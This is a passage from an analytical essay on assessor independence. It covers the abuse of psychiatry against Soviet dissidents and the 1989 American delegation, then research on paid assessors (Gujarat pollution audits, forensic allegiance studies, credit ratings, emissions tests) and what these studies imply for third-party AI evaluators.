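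The seventeen cases are a poor sample. The commission existed to expose abuse, its consultant, Koryagin, shared that aim, and no second psychiatrist examined the patients under the same conditions. But Koryagin had strong personal reasons to keep quiet. Satter had asked him to state publicly that Nikitin was sane and warned him of the risk. The authorities arrested Koryagin four weeks later.

Ada Korotenko's Ukrainian study of sixty former victims is harder to dismiss as propaganda, because the KGB no longer existed by the mid-1990s and the examiners were contradicting their own colleagues. Its main weakness is the delay between diagnosis and re-examination, since an illness can pass in ten or twenty years. Also, as in Koryagin's sample, others had already identified the subjects as victims.

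### The American delegation of 1989

The largest re-examination took place while the Soviet system was still running. American officials, psychiatrists and lawyers negotiated its terms with Soviet negotiators for more than a year. The Soviet negotiators refused to deal with the American Psychiatric Association, one of their harshest critics, but accepted a government delegation that included members of the association. The Soviet Foreign Ministry wanted the visit in order to improve the country's human rights image, but the heads of Soviet psychiatry opposed it.

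According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says*, the delegation had 26 members, including 14 psychiatrists, a psychologist, two lawyers and six interpreters. They visited hospitals between 26 February and 12 March 1989.

The Americans chose whom to see and submitted 37 names months in advance. The American Psychiatric Association had wanted to use only cases it had verified, but the State Department pressed it to add others, and the list turned out to include one man who had died and one who had emigrated. The man who had died, Mikhail Ivankov, was a sailor who had applied for asylum in the United States in the 1950s and then gone home to his family. He had spent more than thirty years in psychiatric hospitals.

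After the negotiators removed four names, 33 remained. The authorities discharged 17 of these people before or during the visit, according to Human Rights Watch. Darrel Regier, the delegation's scientific director, said all 17 left hospital in the three months between the request and the delegation's arrival, and that the team found and interviewed most of them (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*). The Americans examined 15 people in hospital and 12 who had been released.

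The delegation also chose four hospitals to inspect, two of them special hospitals. It named the hospitals only a week before arriving, and its members could move around them freely, according to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights*.

#### How the teams worked

Loren Roth, who led the psychiatrists, describes the interviews in *Jonas Rappeport* (2021), a tribute to one of the examiners. Each of the three teams had a research psychiatrist from the National Institute of Mental Health, a forensic specialist and a Russian-speaking psychiatrist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union. Interviews often lasted five hours. The teams used two standard sets of questions, one for psychotic disorders and one for personality disorders. A third set, written for the visit, covered the patient's arrest, commitment, legal rights and any history of dangerous behaviour. The teams questioned relatives where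 they could, to check the patient's account.

A dispute over the order of the interviews nearly ruined the visit. The Soviet psychiatrists demanded to question each patient first, or jointly with the Americans. Roth refused because he feared they would intimidate the patients. Under the final agreement, Soviet psychiatrists watched the Americans' interview in silence, then questioned the patient without interruption, and afterwards discussed the case with the Americans. The teams examined the released patients in a hotel because those patients never wanted to enter a hospital again.

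The Health Ministry put up many obstacles, and Roth writes that the Americans later learned the KGB had done so too. Officials withheld some patients' records, and delivered others late or failed to copy them as agreed. The delegation had no practical access to police files. The State Department and the Soviet Foreign Ministry had to negotiate each dispute and did not always resolve it.

#### What they found

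The Americans found no mental disorder in five of the 15 people in hospital, under either American or draft international criteria. Two of the five were still being held for anti-Soviet agitation. Nine of the 15 had severe psychotic disorders. Human Rights Watch seems to count six people without a disorder, probably because it lists a recently admitted activist, whom Roth includes in the five, separately.

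Of the 12 released patients, nine showed no sign of any disorder, past or present. The other three had fairly mild symptoms that would not normally justify involuntary treatment in a Western country. The Americans concluded that the authorities had confined 11 of the 12 for essentially political reasons. Soviet psychiatrists had diagnosed schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder in 24 of the 27 people the Americans saw. The Americans rejected well over half of these diagnoses, although they agreed that a third of the 27 were severely ill.

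The delegation acknowledged that its sample was small. It had examined old cases that had reached the West and did not search for new criminal commitments, though it came across one new civil commitment for political reasons. Roth told a congressional commission that the misuse of psychiatry had "not yet come to an end", but the evidence was much stronger on past misuse than on how often it still happened in 1989.

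The delegation also examined how psychiatrists had moved from diagnosis to a finding of non-responsibility. In some cases, psychotic symptoms had led the patient to commit a violent or illegal act. In others, the psychiatrists had treated any diagnosis, past or present, as sufficient, without evidence that it had impaired the person's understanding or control. In a third group, they had treated political activity as the crime, the symptom and the basis of the diagnosis. Joseph Bloom, one of the forensic examiners, reported that Soviet psychiatrists relied on diagnosis and paid almost no attention to the legal test or to what had happened in the patient's life.

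The six-monthly reviews did little to correct this. According to the delegation, the review commissions made no independent decision, and Bloom saw no sign that they asked whether the patient was still dangerous. Patients had no real way to challenge the hospital staff. The delegation's finding that reviews took less than ten minutes rests largely on what patients said, but Soviet staff were open about some things a foreign visitor might have expected them to hide. One doctor told the Americans that she had given a patient an extra injection of an antipsychotic drug as punishment for singing in the shower.

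#### The Soviet reply

*Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* reports that four of the five inpatients the Americans found healthy were free within months, and the fifth was moved from a special hospital to an ordinary one. Alexander Churkin, the Health Ministry's chief psychiatrist, had said that the Americans' opinions would not change how a patient was treated, according to a Soviet article that Reddaway summarised for the US commission.

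The Soviet Foreign Ministry sent the first written reply to the delegation's report. It accepted most of the findings but denied that the abuse had been deliberate or systematic. It also complained that the Americans did not understand Soviet criminal procedure. The complaint was fair, since they had apparently never seen the procedural code, but the code did little to help the Soviet case because it did not require a defendant to be present at his trial. The ministry proposed only that courts summon defendants whose mental condition allowed it.

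A more serious objection was that the Americans had believed whatever the patients told them. Their nine diagnoses of severe psychosis show that they did not accept every patient's view of himself. They also interviewed relatives and let Soviet psychiatrists question each patient. But they could not check many details of arrests and past behaviour, because Soviet officials had withheld the records and police files they needed.

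The Health Ministry's psychiatrist A. S. Karpov gave the Soviet public a different account, saying that the Americans had not found a single person in hospital for political reasons. The authorities had promised to publish the Americans' report in Russian but had not by early 1990, and rank-and-file psychiatrists knew of its contents only from rumour.

### Whether the delegation was disinterested

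The US delegation that investigated Soviet psychiatric abuse was not disinterested by any ordinary standard. The US government paid for it after accusing the Soviet Union of such abuse for years, and the State Department's main purpose was to get victims released. Roth writes that the team expected to find proof of what others had alleged. One member, Peter Reddaway, had co-written two books on the abuse and was an honorary consultant to the American Psychiatric Association. The émigré psychiatrists on the team may also have had strong feelings about the system they had left.

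In 1989, however, the American government also wanted better relations with Moscow. According to Human Rights Watch, the State Department pressed the authors to tone down some of their more critical conclusions. It had also obtained a promise from the American Psychiatric Association not to speak to the press until the report was finished. Some members spoke out anyway because Soviet officials were claiming that the visit had cleared them, and were sharply reprimanded.

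The delegation's results are the best evidence that it did not simply find what it was looking for. Most of the nine people with severe psychosis came from the list that the State Department had pushed for, so the examiners contradicted the government that had sent them. They also had limited room to bend a verdict, because they used fixed questions and published criteria, and a hostile Soviet psychiatrist sat in the room. Their findings that patients were healthy agree with what Soviet psychiatrists had found in Grigorenko's case and with what Ukrainians later found in their own cases.

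The conflict of interest probably harmed the report's timing more than its diagnoses. The report did not appear until July 1989. The executive committee of the World Psychiatric Association had already agreed in May to provisional membership for the Soviet society, and many national societies voted on the question before they could read the Americans' findings.

### Deliberate fraud or sincere overdiagnosis

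By 1989, when the leaders of Soviet psychiatry admitted any errors at all, they blamed "hyperdiagnoses" by overly cautious doctors, Reddaway told the US commission. This milder explanation was convenient for them, but it was partly true.

The World Health Organization's pilot study is the best supporting evidence, because politics had nothing to do with the choice of patients. Psychiatrists in nine countries asked their patients the same questions, and a computer program classified the answers by fixed rules. The program reclassified many of Moscow's schizophrenia cases as non-psychotic. But its rules reflected a narrower idea of schizophrenia than Snezhnevsky's, so a different classification does not prove that a patient was well.

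The 1989 delegation also found overdiagnosis in nonpolitical cases. It met hospital patients who had committed common crimes and whom it considered sane. Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* quotes some signs of personality disorder that the Americans collected. "Unitary activity" meant strong commitment to one cause, such as political reform. "Failure to adapt to society" described a patient who could not live in society without getting arrested.

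William Carpenter, who interviewed released patients for the delegation, remembered one forceful man in his fifties. Carpenter thought a psychiatrist could have seen a touch of mania in him, or a person who might have made a charismatic politician. With symptoms this vague, an honest doctor could make a serious mistake. But Carpenter did not think the abuse depended on the Soviet diagnosis, because a government that wanted to declare its critics ill could have used any diagnostic manual, including the American one.

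Overdiagnosis also fails to explain why the psychiatrists found people with a label of mild schizophrenia not responsible for their actions. It can account for the label, but a person who functions almost normally can usually understand and control what he does. Finding him not responsible required a separate judgment, and the delegation saw little sign that the psychiatrists had thought about it. Nor does overdiagnosis explain why a prisoner whom one commission had found sane was sent across the country for a second opinion.

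The releases before the American visit are also hard to reconcile with sincere belief in the diagnoses. None of the 12 released patients turned out to be psychotic, while nine of the 15 whom the authorities kept were. Officials who really thought that nearly everyone on the list was psychotic would have been unlikely to separate the two groups so well. The authorities may simply have released the best-known dissidents first because their detention did the most damage abroad. Even so, someone decided that a number of supposedly dangerous patients could safely go home within three months of a foreign request.

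Some insiders admitted that the abuses were deliberate. A KGB colonel named Karpovich told the magazine *Ogonyok* that he had taken part in confining sane dissidents. Yury Savenko, a psychiatrist who headed a new independent psychiatric association, quoted L. A. Krasavin, a department head at the Health Ministry, in the newspaper *Meditsinskaya gazeta*. Krasavin said that psychiatrists had "cleaned up" the city on orders before important guests arrived, but that most people did not need an order. Savenko thought that a hint had been enough for everyone to understand what the authorities wanted.

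van Voren (2016), in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, combines the two explanations. He describes cynical leaders and a sincere majority who were cut off from psychiatry abroad. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, but it leaves out the part that the investigators played. When honest psychiatrists disagree about a diagnosis, whoever can choose between them, or ask again, can get the preferred answer without any of them lying. Broad criteria make this easier because they increase the number of psychiatrists who will sincerely give it.

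### The reforms of 1988 and 1989

A decree on psychiatric care came into force on 1 March 1988. It called for the least restrictive conditions that treatment allowed, and it gave people committed under civil rules a right of appeal, first to the chief psychiatrist and then to a court. It did much less for people facing criminal charges. Anyone whose sanity was in doubt after a "socially dangerous" act still had to undergo a forensic examination under the old procedural code. Even the civil rules let a chief psychiatrist order an examination of someone who had broken "the rules of socialist community" if the person seemed ill and was an immediate danger.

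A year later, the American delegation found that officials were largely ignoring the new rules. *Coercive Psychiatry and Human Rights* reports that the legal reforms had "not yet become operational". The rules did little to protect one critic, Sergei Kuznetsov, a journalist in Sverdlovsk. The authorities arrested him in December 1988 for slandering the local police and KGB, and his lawyers could not stop them from having him examined locally and then at the Serbsky. The Serbsky found him fit for trial, and a court sentenced him to three years in a labour camp. He won his release on appeal in January 1990.

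Changes to the criminal law probably mattered more. In April 1989 the authorities rewrote Article 70 and repealed Article 190-1. Dissidents sent to forensic psychiatrists had usually been charged under one of these articles, so the changes left investigators with fewer grounds for requesting psychiatric examinations.

#### The transfer of the special hospitals

The Health Ministry took over 11 of the 16 special hospitals, which were renamed "strict observation" hospitals. The American delegation found the same buildings, staff and practices. Doctors kept their MVD ranks and still worked within a chain of command.

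This was the basis of Reddaway's objection that the MVD still employed the key staff. The health minister, Evgeny Chazov, had just told the new Soviet parliament that the transfer was one of the guarantees against abuse. Reddaway thought the transfer left the MVD with strong influence over the hospitals, since the people who had run them for the police had kept their jobs and their old habits. He estimated that the authorities had carried out perhaps a tenth of the necessary reforms.

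Patients at Sychevka, in the Smolensk region, made a similar complaint. The Health Ministry had taken over their hospital in January 1989. On 1 December that year, 17 patients signed an appeal describing beatings and the use of drugs as punishment. Supporters smuggled it out, and activists in Moscow gave it to foreign campaigners the following March. Nobody outside the hospital seems to have checked the allegations by then, but the appeal gave enough names, dates and exact medical terms to make checking possible. It suggests that the change of ministry did little for patients while the same people stayed in charge.

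#### The dispute over a review commission

Former patients wanted someone to overturn their diagnoses, and critics at home and abroad had asked since the 1970s for an independent body to review disputed cases. In December 1989 the official psychiatric society announced a commission "to Prevent the Use of Psychiatry for Non-Medical Purposes". The society insisted the commission was not under the Health Ministry, the party or the state. But the commission reported to the society's board, and several months later critics still did not know who its members were or where to write to it.

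Human Rights Watch wanted a commission that included nobody from the official society or the Health Ministry, and wanted independent psychiatrists to help choose its members. Popov proposed a commission under the Supreme Soviet, outside any government department, but parliament did not vote on it. Both proposals rested on the reasonable objection that the society's leaders had made or defended the diagnoses the commission was supposed to review.

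The authorities also tried to take over Savenko's Independent Psychiatric Association, which had formed in Moscow in 1988 and examined people who wanted a second opinion. In August 1989 unknown intruders searched one of its flats, ignored the valuables and took drafts of documents for a forthcoming congress. The association later expelled some members, and Karpov, from the Health Ministry, helped them call a meeting in Savenko's absence and elect a new president. When the original group threw the rebels out, officials helped them set up a second association under the same name, so a former patient looking for an independent opinion could easily have gone to the wrong one. Only the new association received legal status.

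### The World Psychiatric Association

The World Psychiatric Association could not order the Soviet Union to release anyone, but it could withhold recognition from Soviet psychiatrists. After the association condemned Soviet abuses of psychiatry in 1977, Western member societies sent lists of patients and asked for evidence that they belonged in hospital. The Soviet society supplied only superficial information about a few cases. It resigned in 1983, complaining of a "slanderous campaign". Satter thought Koryagin's arrest had made expulsion almost certain, because a government had imprisoned a psychiatrist for his diagnoses.

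The Soviet society applied to return in 1989. The American Psychiatric Association, which now had the delegation's report, decided in September not to support readmission. The world association's leadership was more sympathetic. At its Athens congress in October, the Soviet delegation included senior psychiatrists, but Yury Reshetov of the Foreign Ministry did the negotiating. Semyon Gluzman, the psychiatrist who had gone to prison for protesting against the abuse, spoke for the other side because the authorities had refused visas to Savenko's group.

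At first Reshetov would say only that abuse "could have taken place". Western delegates told him this was not enough, and he eventually accepted a statement that past political conditions had created an environment in which psychiatric abuse occurred for non-medical reasons, "including political" ones. The statement did not identify anyone who had committed the abuse. The Soviet society also wrote to the American and British societies to withdraw its accusation of slander.

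The congress readmitted the Soviet society by 291 votes to 45, with 19 abstentions. The main condition was an inspection within a year. If the inspectors found that the political abuse continued, a special assembly would consider suspending the society. The congress also admitted Savenko's association, without conditions. Koryagin resigned his membership in protest.

Within a week, a Soviet delegate asked the association to change "occurred" to "may have occurred" in the text and to delete the word "political" from "political conditions". The association refused. Most Soviet newspapers reported the vote as a triumph and left out the conditions. An inspection team visited in 1991, after the agreed deadline.

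van Voren credits the threat of isolation with helping to end the abuse, because the Soviet leadership cared about losing face. The order of events gives him some support. Officials released patients while negotiating the American visit, and the Foreign Ministry pushed the psychiatrists into concessions that they had refused for years. But Mikhail Gorbachev was freeing other political prisoners at the same time, and the resignation of 1983 had brought no comparable change. Outside pressure seems to have worked once part of the Soviet government wanted the same result.

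### Russia after 1991

Russia adopted a law on psychiatric care in July 1992. It guaranteed psychiatrists' professional independence and required a judge to rule on an involuntary admission within five days. In 1999, however, Tamara Rakevich, a patient in Yekaterinburg, waited 40 days for a court to review her case. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in October 2003 that Russia had broken both its own law and international law. Savenko (2003) called the circumstances of her case very typical. Her case was not political, but a dissident would have depended on the same courts to enforce the deadline.

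Psychiatric commitments for political reasons almost stopped after the Soviet Union broke up. Van Voren reports that other abuses replaced them. Relatives had people declared ill to take their property, and criminals bribed psychiatrists for a diagnosis that would keep them out of prison. Political cases increased again from the early 2000s, particularly in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 2016 he did not yet see a systematic policy. Most victims had come into conflict with regional officials or with private enemies who could bribe the courts. He mentions one prominent exception, Mikhail Kosenko, whom a Russian court had sent for compulsory treatment after a protest in Moscow. Van Voren attributes Kosenko's release from hospital after six months to international attention.

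That judgement predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the new laws against criticising the army. In 2023 a court in St Petersburg ordered compulsory psychiatric treatment for Viktoria Petrova, whom prosecutors had charged over anti-war posts on social media. As in the Soviet cases, a charge over expressed opinions led to a psychiatric examination and then to court-ordered treatment. One case cannot show how often this now happens, but it does show that it is still possible despite the 1992 law.

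## What experiments and market data show about paid assessors

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of money on assessors from the Soviet record, because the state that paid the psychiatrists could also punish them. In other fields, the worst an assessor usually risks is losing a client. Researchers studying those fields have compared assessors who differed only in who hired them, and have compared the same assessors before and after a change in who paid.

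### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The formal rules are strict. Audit teams need technical qualifications and must renew their certificates every two years. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

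Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told them that the existing audits were unreliable. Prices also suggested this. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

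The experiment included all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and 233 of them, chosen at random, came under a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these plants a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat readings, called *back-checks*, tested the auditors' accuracy. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

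The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, which their auditors had no reason to expect. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with a second measurement under both schemes.

Under the old scheme, auditors reported nearly 85% of readings as within the legal limit. In the back-checks, 56% were. Auditors tended to place the false readings just under the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very clean results. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

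Under the new scheme, the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about five. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both schemes at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new scheme, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the back-check from each reading, found a difference in the same direction, but it used far fewer readings and the difference could be due to chance.

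The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

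Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or had the plant's utilities cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when plants were less than 50% over the limit. Accurate audits therefore mattered most to factories that feared a serious penalty.

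### Which part of the scheme did the work

The new scheme changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked the result. Every plant in the scheme got all of these changes, so the experiment shows that the combination worked but not whether back-checks alone, for example, would have done nearly as well. Testing that would have required randomly assigning different parts of the scheme to different plants, and 473 plants were too few.

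They also doubted that each part would work on its own. An auditor who got a higher fee but no checks could keep the money and go on inventing readings. Back-checks would do little if factories could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. The experiment did not test this reasoning about incentives, but it fits what the auditors had been doing.

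There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at the plants under the new scheme fell gradually during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, while reported pollution at the other plants stayed level. The jump suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, provided nothing else changed for only one group then.

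The evidence on back-checks comes from the end of the study, when the colleges started checking plants that were still under the old scheme. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at those plants, although the factories still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative. If it is right, an outside check can improve the work of assessors whom the interested party pays.

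The experiment provides no comparable evidence on the separate effects of random assignment and central payment, because both were in place throughout. It also did not test whether an industry would keep paying into a central pool, since the researchers raised the money themselves. Two years may have been too short for auditors and factories to find ways around the scheme. For example, Duflo and colleagues mention that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

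The researchers estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant, against benefits of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Forensic experts who think they work for one side

Auditors in Gujarat who reported readings they hadn't taken knew their reports were false. But many Soviet psychiatrists seem to have believed their diagnoses, so a study of experts who try to be objective is a better guide to their errors.

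In American court cases, opposing experts who scored the same sex offender with the same instrument tended to produce scores that favored the side that hired them. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) gives two possible explanations. Lawyers may pick experts who already favor their side, or experts may begin to favor a side once it has hired them. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using court records, because lawyers always choose their experts before the scoring starts.

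*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested the second explanation, known as *adversarial allegiance*. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and randomly assigned each expert to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence.

According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered experts free training in two common instruments in return for a later session of paid scoring, at $100 a file. The training drew 118 experts from 15 states. Three weeks later, 108 of them returned and met a retired lawyer who was working with the researchers. He told half of them that he represented the prosecution, and the other half that he represented the defence, in a large case involving sex offenders whom the state might detain after their sentences.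 He talked for about 15 minutes. The files came from real past cases, with the names removed. Only four of the experts guessed that the consultation was a fiction.

One instrument was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a clinician scores traits such as lack of remorse, for a total of up to 40 points. The other was the Static-99, which estimates a sex offender's risk of reoffending mostly from recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions.

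The PCL-R scores differed most between the two sides. In all three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then compared every possible pair of a prosecution expert and a defence expert, as in a trial where each side calls its own. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary error should produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs.

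The differences on the Static-99 were in the same direction but smaller. Palo Alto University attributes this to the Static-99's more structured scoring, since the PCL-R leaves more to the clinician's judgement. Across the instruments and cases, effect sizes reached *d* = 0.85, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did.

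The experiment varied which side the experts expected to help but not their payment, since both groups received the same fee. It had no group working for a neutral client such as a court, so it cannot show whether both sides moved away from an accurate score or only one did. But the pressure on the experts was very light. They had one short meeting with a stranger, while an expert in ordinary practice may depend on the same law firms for years.

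Afterwards the researchers sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the rest. Most still thought the problem lay with others, which Murrie and Boccaccini call a "blind spot". Experts in public employment suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Selection also plays a part. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 American forensic psychologists about whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Most would work for either side or for the court. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and on average they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would accept anyone. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence, and 42 would refuse such cases altogether. The survey recorded what experts said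 they would do, not which cases they took, but it suggests that they sort themselves before any client can influence them. A party that chooses its own assessor can therefore benefit from both the views the assessor already holds and the loyalty that develops after hiring.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later research mostly supports the allegiance effect, though not in every setting. Two Canadian field studies found that PCL-R scores differed depending on whether the prosecution, the defence or the court had appointed the expert. Like the American court records, these studies cannot rule out selection.

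Laboratory results are less consistent. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment in which experts judged police interviews with child witnesses. Contrary to the summary's title, the researchers concluded that allegiance was more likely when the evidence was *not* blatantly flawed. Experts for the two sides presumably have less to disagree about when an interview is obviously bad.

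A team led by Melanie Sauerland produced allegiance in mock experts by giving them letters from the defence or the prosecution. Another team using the same letters and other materials did not. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, review both attempts and add an experiment in which 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant read a letter and the notes of a phone call from either the defence, a lawyer representing the alleged victim, or the court, and then rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100.

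Participants' ratings did not differ significantly according to who had supposedly hired them, but their choice of evidence differed slightly. Those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1.

This finding weakens the idea that any expert will follow any client, but it does not overturn the American result. The participants received a voucher worth five or seven euros and knew they were in a study, and over half of them were still students. German experts also learn to rule out every other explanation before they call a statement credible, and ratings were low in all the groups, which left little room for a difference. The result for the ratings just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06), and the sample was smaller than the researchers had planned.

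One possible remedy was a structured method from intelligence analysis, which half of the participants used. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each hypothesis, and favoured the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to the ratings or the choice of evidence. The Sauerland team had also told participants to consider evidence on both sides, without success. Careful instructions apparently do not reliably cancel a client's influence on experts, although an instrument that leaves less to judgement, such as the Static-99, does seem to limit it.

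### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The large American agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Under this arrangement, called *issuer-pays*, the company being rated chooses and pays the agency.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used a gap between two rating agencies' changes in payment model as a natural experiment. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1970, according to the researchers' 2011 summary of the study, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and no longer differed from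 those of Moody's.

Comparing two ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations, such as a change in the economy that affected all borrowers. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds for which it had a stronger conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by a higher expected fee or lower credit quality.

A higher rating can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compares the same agencies' ratings with later defaults. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to those of agencies that still charged investors. On this view, the ratings rose because they were better informed. An issuer that pays for a rating may be more willing to show the agency its books.

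The two findings are compatible, because better information could have improved the ratings as a whole while the conflict of interest inflated some of them. Better information would explain higher ratings for risky bonds if S&P had previously been too cautious for lack of it, but it is less clear why this would favour issuers likely to pay large fees. Neither study randomly assigned who paid, and Jiang and colleagues compared only two agencies.

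Later research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that the conflict persisted. One study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and another that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake. Another study found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings of complex debt products judged them more accurately than the staff who dealt with new business.

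### Vehicle tests and competition for customers

Clients who pay only the normal fee can still influence an assessor by taking their business elsewhere. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on the fee. Most stations also repaired cars, and a driver who came back for repairs brought in far more than the test fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

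Stations passed more cars when they had more rivals nearby. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means each extra rival led a station to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have resulted in a fail over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

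Nobody retested the cars, so the researchers inferred leniency from the pattern of results. They checked whether the effect appeared where stations had a reason and an opportunity to cheat. It did not appear at stations that had no customers to lose because they tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's or a utility's. It also did not appear for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch stations.

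The test for opportunity used a rule that changed with model year. A mechanic can help a car pass by erasing its stored fault codes shortly before the test, but this leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks in cars of model year 2000 or earlier and only one in later cars, which made this method much harder to use on the newer cars. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars but had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Better service or more skilful repairs would be unlikely to produce such a sharp difference between model years.

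Bennett and colleagues still caution that their results are not definitive evidence of cause, because the stations' locations were not random. Owners open stations where they expect business, and crowded areas may differ from others in ways the data do not record.

Each additional nearby rival raised new stations' pass rates about four times as much as it raised those of established stations, although new stations with no competitor nearby were stricter than established ones. About 40% of new stations stopped testing within a year, so they had more reason to worry about losing customers.

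The inspectors mostly earned hourly wages and seldom took bribes. Earlier research found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new station. This suggests that leniency was mainly a policy of the business, not a failing of individual inspectors. It persisted despite enforcement. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 after audits and complaints.

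The Gujarat experiment left open whether a fixed fee alone is enough to protect an assessor who needs the client's future business. New York's system shows that it is not. The state set the price, but owners still chose the station, so stations had a reason to please them. More competition can make this problem worse. Credit ratings may show the same effect, since they rose after a third large agency entered the market, according to a study that Bennett and colleagues cite.

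### How the evidence bears on AI evaluators

None of these researchers studied AI evaluators, so the size of the effects they found, such as the 80% fall in false reports after the Gujarat reform, does not carry over to AI testing. The studies are more useful for judging which pressures are plausible and which parts of an evaluation they would affect.

The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence that a change in incentives can make the same assessors report more truthfully. But it relied on quantities that a second team could measure with the same equipment. Some AI results can be checked in nearly the same way. A second evaluator can rerun a set of hacking tasks and count how many the model completes, if the developer provides the same version of the model and the same settings. Whether a company's safeguards are adequate for release is a judgement, and two competent evaluators may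 honestly disagree about it. A back-check of that judgement would be less informative, and a bonus for agreeing with it could reward conformity.

The scheme could also draw on several dozen certified audit firms, each able to do the work after a short visit. Random assignment offers less protection when only a few organisations have the skills for a test. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an assessor must first spend time learning about the client. The factories cut their pollution mainly where the regulator imposed severe penalties. Likewise, more accurate evaluations would not by themselves make a developer change a model.

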